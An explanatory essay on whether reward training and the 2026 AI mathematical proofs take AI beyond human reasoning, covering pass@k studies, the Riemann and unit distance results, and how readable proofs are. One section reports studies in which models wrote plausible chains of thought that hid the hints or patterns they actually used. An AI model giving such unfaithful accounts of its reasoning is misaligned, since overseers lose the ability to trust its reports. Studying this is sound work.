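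Brinkmann and colleagues give three conditions for a machine's discovery to last: people seldom find it themselves, they can learn it and pass it on, and they can see that it works better. In computer simulations, machines helped only if learners copied the most successful player. When learners copied someone at random, a strategy that was hard to discover did not spread. Learning from a superhuman system therefore depends partly on whether people can check that its strategies work better. In games, people can use the final score to decide which player to copy, but many decisions outside games have no clear score.

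Explanations in words might help where examples are not enough. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning from superhuman systems is becoming easier because some can now explain their choices in English. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the system found its answer. A chess program could find a winning move by searching millions of positions and still give a player a short, correct reason why the move works. The player could check that reason on the board and use it in other games. But if the move is good and the stated reason is wrong, the player might learn a false rule.

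Some discoveries may have no short explanation. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level. Biologists use its predictions, but Brinkmann and colleagues think it has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, the way AlphaGo gave people new intuitions about Go. Scientists can still test a predicted shape in the laboratory, so they can rely on AlphaFold's results without being able to make the predictions themselves.

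## Does training by reward take language models beyond human reasoning?

After a base model has learned from human writing, developers usually train it by reward on tasks such as competition mathematics or code that has to pass tests. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because the reward depends only on the answer, the model might find methods that nobody has used, as AlphaGo Zero did with some corner sequences in Go. Or it might only get better at choosing the right method among those it learned from people.

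In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, often eight. An attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable.

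If all eight attempts fail, every value is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from that problem. Reward can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes produces, which is the main reason to expect it to sharpen the abilities a model already has.

The main reason to expect new abilities is that small improvements compound. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 56 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new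 kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell sharpening from new ability, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring how many of the problems it can solve at all.

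If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the number c that are right, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong.

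Suppose a test has two problems, and two models try each problem ten times. The base model solves the first problem three times and the second once. The reward-trained model solves the first nine times and never solves the second.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Reward-trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

At k = 5, for example, the base model scores 1 − 21/252, or 0.92, on the first problem and 1 − 126/252, or 0.50, on the second, for an average of 0.71. The reward-trained model is more useful to someone who needs an answer on the first try, but someone who can make ten attempts and has a way to recognise the right one would do better with the base model.

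### The case that reward only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing reward-trained models with their original versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better at k = 1, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

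In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on competition problems. After 450 training steps, the share of new problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) had risen from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) had fallen from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than one percentage point.

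Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a base model solved 23 at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the words in the reward-trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of training by reward don't teach new ways to reason. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its own base model at every number of attempts (k).

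Some researchers attribute the difference between reward training in language models and in AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. Go has about 250 legal moves a turn, which gives roughly 10²⁴ sequences of ten moves. A language model may choose from 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at every step, which gives 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. A model trained by reward alone would almost never receive one. Training on human text first gives the model a starting point, but also keeps its attempts close to what people have written.

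### Were the base models guessing?

Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer to about 64 per cent of the problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that base models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if its answer is right and another AI model approves its chain of thought. By this measure, a reward-trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was none on a test with many physics problems.

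This reply depends on the judge, which has proved unreliable. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, so that the steps no longer fitted together. Three judges accepted 93, 98 and 90 per cent of the original solutions, and 93, 98 and 92 per cent of the altered ones. The third judge, which Wen and colleagues had used, also accepted most solutions with a wrong final answer.

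Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the judge's verdicts by hand, so the guessing they describe is real. But Yue and colleagues also read solutions by hand, and they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 out of 25 of the hardest problems that a base model had solved on a test of school arithmetic. They saw the same crossover in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible. Guessing probably makes the base models look better at mathematics than they are, but it can't explain the whole result.

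### Longer training and harder puzzles

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suggested in 2025 that earlier experiments had been too short and too focused on mathematics. Using a method they called ProRL, they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts they gave it.

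*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested the same models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model succeeded on the first attempt 96 per cent of the time and the original model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. Across 3,404 questions, a later ProRL model solved 48 that the original had not and failed 175 that the original had solved. But ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested.

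Some of these comparisons allow too many attempts for pass@k to be informative. Wu and colleagues report that the original model solved 93 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83 per cent for ProRL, but random guessing would solve nearly all of them with that many attempts. A language model also normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the original model could produce any solution given enough attempts. A "new ability" therefore has to mean a solution that the original model would not find in a feasible number of attempts. By that definition, ProRL gained a few abilities and lost more.

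### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but that the model stopped solving a larger number, and these losses grew as training went on. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

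Chen and colleagues attribute the losses in pass@256 to training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can reinforce a wrong approach before the model has tried a right one.

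However, the evidence for gains may include some problems that the base model could already solve on rare attempts. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time.

The decline is not universal either. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a small model from scratch and applied reward at different stages. When they applied it directly to the base model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, reward raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the imitation stage causes the narrowing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' main comparison also skipped that stage. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal the crossover.

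Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that scores rose even in a model that had already been through other training. Between an early and a late stage of training by reward, its pass@1 on school arithmetic rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They also planted errors in its solutions and fitted probes to detect them from its activations. The probes worked about equally well at every stage, which suggests that the model's internal representation of these errors had not changed. But the earliest version they examined already had 200 steps of training, so they would have missed any earlier change.

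### Combining skills

The most informative experiments use artificial tasks, because researchers can control what the model knows beforehand. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but not how to apply one after the other. Training by reward then taught the models to combine them as f(g(x)), a skill that also helped them in new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports, by contrast, that reward extended a model's skill from two-part problems to longer ones only if the model had already seen some two-part examples.

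*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 52817 into 28175 and then 58175. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem that combined them in 64 attempts. Training by reward didn't help two of the models, but the third improved from 0 to 48 per cent on a single attempt. Before this training, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and the training built on those rare successes.

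A few examples gave the other models the same starting point. After one of them was given 100 combined problems, its pass@1 was 6 per cent and its pass@64 was 18 per cent. Training by reward raised these figures to 45 and 48 per cent. Cai and colleagues used a similar approach on real mathematics. They gave models a stronger model's solutions to a small number of problems at the edge of their ability, then trained them by reward, and repeated this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary training by reward. In that case the new methods came from the stronger model, and reward made them reliable.

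Systems that use tools may have more room to explore. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information, including for questions where the result of one search is needed to decide the next, such as the nationality of a film's director. The reward-trained model scored slightly lower than the original at k = 1 (33.5 per cent compared with 36.3) but higher at k = 64 (81 per cent compared with 77), the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. However, the difference at k = 64 comes from five questions gained and one lost out of 100. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this good would occur about one time in nine.

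So reward can create abilities in the practical sense, but it needs at least an occasional success to start from. These experiments provide less evidence about whether such training takes models beyond human reasoning, because pass@k compares a trained model with its base model, which may already produce rare solutions that no person would find. Nearly all the models tested were small, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 are far more capable, and nobody has published a comparable study of them.

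### Does the reasoning still look human?

Training that rewards only correct answers does not encourage a model to write clearly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reward without first using worked solutions as examples. The model became very good at competition mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's scores.

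That loss might mean that mixing languages helped the model reason, but almost any extra constraint could have slightly reduced its performance. Bilingual people often switch languages too, and someone who knows both languages can follow the model's steps. Later models routinely switch languages. Taşaltı and colleagues found that models answering Turkish and Portuguese problems in their "thinking" mode wrote nearly every chain of thought in English or a mixture of languages.

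Odd vocabulary is harder to explain. Extracts published in 2025 from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 repeat words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" where they make no ordinary sense. The words might be a private shorthand, or they might be meaningless habits that training never removed because they did no harm. Researchers could test this by replacing the words with plain English and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

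Even a readable chain of thought may not be what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned using it only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

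Other experiments change the text to see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, and found that the model's answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks and hardly at all in others. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small models to write rows of dots before answering, which let them solve certain problems they could not solve without the dots. The dots gave the models more room to compute, but a reader could learn nothing from them.

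Training by reward puts some pressure on models to reason soundly. Wen and colleagues prove that it favours correct chains of thought on average, provided that they lead to the right answer more often than flawed ones. Suppose half of a model's chains are correct and lead to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the flawed half do so 20 per cent of the time. The average score is 0.55, and correct chains score on average about 0.7 standard deviations above it, while flawed ones score about 0.7 below. But the proof doesn't show that the model's internal computation follows the written steps. For hard problems with many dependent steps, a model probably has to write intermediate results, which gives anyone supervising it through its chain of thought better evidence of its method than when it could have answered immediately.

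### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that human data limits what AI can achieve. They think developers have used most of the best human data, and that it can't contain new theorems and technologies because nobody has discovered them. They want AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results, rather than on a person's opinion of an untried plan.

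They support this with a historical comparison. A system that imitated human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that did so 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They expect AI to need to test its ideas against the world, because that is how people got past each stage. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems that learn from experience to find others.

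An imitator can outperform the people it learned from, so the claim that human data caps ability is too strong. Human records also contain facts that contradict the theories of their time. A model trained on everything written by 1900 would have had access to measurements of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Nobody knows whether it could have worked out general relativity from them. But Silver and Sutton are surely right that any such system would eventually need measurements that no one had yet made.

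A more practical objection is that learning from experience has so far worked best where a system can gain experience quickly. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games within days, while a single trial of a medicine can take years. Good measures of success are also scarce. A system rewarded for exam results might teach pupils to pass exams and little else. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could adjust the rewards according to how satisfied they are with the results, but this makes the system depend on human judgement again.

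The pass@k experiments support both sides. They suggest that experience alone is a poor starting point for a language model, which needs human text to get its first rewards. But Yue and colleagues don't think the limits they found are permanent. They suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment could help, and cite Silver and Sutton's essay in support of longer interaction.

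In online discussions, sceptics of language models have proposed a much harder test. They would seal millions of copies of a model in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then open it to see whether the copies had invented new sciences, as people did over a similar period. The copies would need some way to decide which of their ideas to keep, or their errors would build up. If they succeeded, most of their knowledge would eventually come from that selection process rather than from the human writing they started with. The sceptics think today's language models could never do this. Published studies can't settle the question, because they typically train a model for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps on a fixed set of problems.

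## Are the AI mathematical proofs of 2026 beyond human methods?

In 2026, language models settled hundreds of open mathematical questions, including one from 1859. These results are better evidence about the limits of language models than small models' scores on competition problems. People can also examine the proofs to see whether they use familiar methods and whether anyone can follow them.

The systems did more than retrieve answers. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes an independent trial, First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but whose solutions they had never posted online. Experts marked attempts by four AI systems, which used models available to the public in May. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars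 per problem.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 have four such pairs, while two equilateral triangles that share a side have five, also with four points. Erdős believed that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n¹⁺ᵟ for any fixed δ above zero. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had found an infinite family of arrangements with "a polynomial improvement", meaning they exceed this limit for some fixed δ.

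People soon understood the construction well enough to use it. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, checked it and wrote it up, and that Will Sawin of Princeton then sharpened the result. A week after the announcement, other researchers adapted the main technique to disprove a second major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). kolaking's *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning* (2026) identifies this as the sum-product conjecture, that any large set of n numbers has close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. For example, the set 1, 2, 3, 4 has seven sums and nine products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 has ten sums and seven products.

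Reusing a proof's technique is better evidence of understanding than checking the proof, because a person can check every step without seeing which steps matter. The unit distance result was new, but people could learn from it within days, so it was comprehensible as well as checkable.

### Six hundred and fifty failed ideas

Anthropic's August result is the best documented case of how an AI system found a proof. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line, where the first coordinate (the real part) is 1/2. Before August, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of those zeros lie on the line.

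Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this figure to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly variants of "keep going", asked it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, separate copies of the model that worked on different parts of the problem. They ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's arguments.

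The work was organised much like a research group's. According to the session record Anthropic published, a coordinating copy of Claude did almost no mathematics. It gave each subagent a written brief with a target, a list of earlier reports and usually a forecast of the outcome. Each subagent also had to try its argument on a control case, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Number theorists use the same check, because an argument that would also prove the hypothesis for such a function must contain a mistake.

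The argument combined earlier human work. Several mathematicians had recently extended a method from 1973 so that it no longer assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude joined their results to a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. In Claude's argument, zeros on the line contribute positively to a certain expression and zeros off the line contribute negatively. Claude then used an inequality to limit how large the negative part could be. By a simpler inequality of this type, if the numbers in a list add up to a positive number S and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of them must be positive. For example, if the sum is 10 and the squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers are positive, however long the list is.

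The whole effort took 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words. A person writing 30 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about four and a half years to write that much, and 60 people would need about four weeks. At a tenth of that speed, the group would need nine months. So, at the level of written steps, an organised group could have carried out this process in a feasible time, which makes it a human-like method.

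That conclusion assumes that the written steps led to the result, which is somewhat uncertain from the record. In Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, a transcript of one subagent's work, the central argument appears all at once after about 37 minutes in which the subagent wrote almost nothing. The subagent then listed ways the argument could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new", and the coordinator replied that it expected an error. A careful mathematician might react the same way, but the transcript doesn't show where the idea came from.

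### Hundreds of problems at three hours each

OpenAI published more results, including ten in August. One of the ten was the first example of a non-sofic group, a long-sought object in algebra. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at list prices, and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

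On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Each solution took on average the equivalent of three hours of computing with the company's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that most came from a single prompt that told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others.

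Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of computing corresponds to between 1 and 20 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, or 7.5 million words, a person working at the slower speed above would need about 14 years for one problem, and a group of 60 would need about three months. If all 4,000 attempts were that long, they would take one person about 57,000 years. The world's mathematicians could in principle share that work, but it would be close to the limit of what people could organise, and they couldn't have done it in a few weeks. The October work therefore differed from human work mainly in scale.

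The best-known result in the release is also about the zeta function. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas previously nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Mathematicians call this a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It limits how far the number of primes below x can be from the predicted number. For x = 10²⁴, ignoring slowly growing factors, the limit is about 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full Riemann hypothesis.

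OpenAI released two manuscripts on this problem. The first is 199 pages long and proves the boundary of 7/8. The second proves a weaker boundary of 11/12, and people edited it to make it easier to read. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alexander Dunn had examined the second manuscript and believed it was correct. It also reports that techniques he had developed earlier with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the work. The weaker theorem was more useful to people in one respect, because specialists could read its proof sooner.

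### What Alpöge chose and what Claude supplied

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. In a statement quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge distinguishes his contribution from Claude's.

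The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting, where functions much like polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every zero is repeated five times, at most 20 of them are different. To show that an equation has few solutions, a mathematician can therefore look for a polynomial with a highly repeated zero at each solution. The usual way to detect a repeated zero is to differentiate. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero at x = 2, and so are its first and second derivatives. But differentiation does not apply to whole numbers, so the method does not carry over to ordinary primes.

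Alpöge directed the work from a much simpler problem, in which two quite different ideas worked together, to a richer, analogous one. This led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would take the place of one repetition in Stepanov's argument.

Claude proposed the length of the chain, which was √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X. A count up to a million would therefore need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but he also asked what else the length could have been. He wrote that there were tens of such contributions and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

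Claude thus contributed ideas as well as details, while Alpöge's main contribution was to choose an analogy worth pursuing. With Deep Blue, by contrast, people supplied the chess knowledge and the machine did the calculation. It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's choice of analogy mattered. In August, Claude had failed to prove the same hypothesis with almost no mathematical guidance, but the version Alpöge used three months later may have been more capable.

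Alpöge's account of Claude's part is also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in what Claude had worked out. He based his description on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies one of the gaps as higher-rank automorphic forms, the more complicated of the symmetric functions in the argument.

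An author's inability to explain his own proof is a striking sign of a method beyond human reach, but mathematicians have been in a similar position before. About a hundred of them produced the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills more than 10,000 journal pages. Probably very few people have ever understood all of it. But someone understood each part of that proof when it was written, which isn't true of the Riemann proof.

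### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent programs confirmed every step the next day. He had no readable version and described the written proof as more than 250,000 pages long, though WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called this figure a joke. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

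The proof became much shorter within days. McBurnett lists a version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude, along with several attempts to explain the proof. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports the shortest Lean version.

| Text | Length | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | Alpöge and Claude |
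| First shortened proof | About 300,000 lines | Sernau and colleagues, with Claude |
| Second shortened proof | About 76,000 lines | A team of mathematicians |
| Exposition | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini, under Michael Rubinstein's direction |
| Outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | Published by Rubinstein |
| Readable account | 73 pages | Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude as drafter |

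At one line a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need 97 years to read the original but only about five months to read the shortest version. More than 99.5 per cent of the original was therefore unnecessary, and Alpöge said the code was full of garbage. Its length was mostly a sign of careless writing, not of an idea too large for people to understand.

Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, which Anthropic published in late November, gives a rough idea of how long a 76,000-line proof might be on paper. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, about which calculations have short methods. therandomarchivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* gives the proof's length as 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. If the two sets of code are similarly dense, the Riemann proof might also fit into a paper of ordinary length. The comparison is crude,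 because people had already compressed the Riemann code as far as they could, and because a paper can rely on earlier theorems without repeating them. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, was more cautious, telling WIRED soon after the Riemann announcement that the community might reduce a readable version to under 10,000 pages, or perhaps under 1,000.

As of 30 November, the most recent explanations did not fully show that humans understood the proof. Adriazola's account lists the steps accepted on trust, and AI systems drafted both that account and Rubinstein's long exposition. People can still learn from AI-written texts, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields medallists were beginning to understand the proof. But a readable text doesn't establish that anyone has understood it. The clearest test will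 be whether mathematicians can use the method for something new without help.

McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of functions, though the result still depends on three published theorems. This shows that the method is reusable, but because Axiom builds AI systems for mathematics, it is weaker evidence of human understanding than the reuse of the unit distance technique.

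### A proof attempt written by a person

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public another attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written it without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI notes that the draft was unfinished. It was 940 pages long, several times the length of the expositions of Alpöge and Claude's proof.

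About ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, though many errors in a draft may be slips that the author can correct. More seriously, the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo would have to find another way to prove that step, which is as hard as proving the hypothesis itself.

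Masullo's attempt was human in origin, and a person had thought through its steps, but it did not prove the theorem. Alpöge and Claude's attempt did prove it, although at first nobody could say why it worked. The comparison also weakens the argument from length, because Masullo, working alone, produced 940 pages that other mathematicians had not managed to assess in months.

### Old techniques in new places

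The strongest sign of a human-like method is that much of the mathematics came from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a smooth shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-term average behaviour. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

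The quasi-Riemann proof is similar. Leech and colleagues report that it contains a new sieve, a tool for separating primes from other numbers, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They summarise its originality with another commentator's phrase, "nothing much", followed by a question mark. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that "no one ever imagined" anyone would prove such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both judgements can be right, because Calegari was surprised by which theorem could be proved, while the other remark was about the tools used.

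In March, Tao had told an interviewer that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The proof Alpöge describes looks more like a new connection, since it uses Stepanov's idea in the theory of automorphic forms. But Alpöge expects to need better concepts to explain it, so it may still involve a new type of mathematics.

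Most mathematicians combine known techniques most of the time. A language model has an advantage at this because it has been trained on papers from every field, while a specialist in geometry may never read one in ergodic theory. We would expect this kind of success from interpolation, Cunningham's name for combining facts that no single person knows all of. Sauer recognized his own trick, which suggests that people can still follow such combinations.

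Some results departed further from what specialists were trying. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers. They had hoped to settle the version for fractions by using a certain type of formula to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 62-page proof does not use such a formula. This approach was unexpected, but going around an obstacle is a familiar way to make progress in mathematics.

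However, a finished paper shows which techniques a proof uses, not how the system found them. The paper would look the same whether the model reasoned its way to the proof or tested a million combinations and wrote up the one that worked. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a lecture in which Tao described current tools as "very opaque about their process". Familiar techniques are therefore good evidence about whether people can understand a proof and where its methods came from, but weaker evidence about whether people could imitate the way the system found it.

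### Were they mostly counterexamples?

A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all objects of some type. If AI systems succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, it would suggest they were searching through huge numbers of candidates, as chess programs do. General proofs usually need a longer chain of argument. In August, Gowers (2026) pointed out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models could prove difficult statements too, but that almost all the most famous problems they had solved by then were conjectures disproved by counterexamples. These included the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about polynomials that Alpöge had settled with Claude in the summer.

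Later results don't support the idea that the systems are mainly good at counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21 per cent. The most famous result of the year, the Riemann hypothesis, is a general theorem about infinitely many zeros of the zeta function.

The share depends on what counts as a counterexample, which Gowers shows is not obvious. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number above some number N is the sum of three primes. This formally refutes the claim that no such N exists, but nobody would call N a counterexample, because the difficult part was proving something about all the odd numbers above it. The unit distance result is a counterexample that also needed a proof about an infinite family.

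Most of the October results are general proofs, but this is only modest evidence of a human-like method, because a system can also find a general proof by trying many approaches, as Claude's 650 failed ideas illustrate. Gowers argued separately in August that if language models were better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. The flood came two months later, but the model left more than nine in ten of the problems unsolved, so the results do not establish that it was better at everything.

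### First proofs and right proofs

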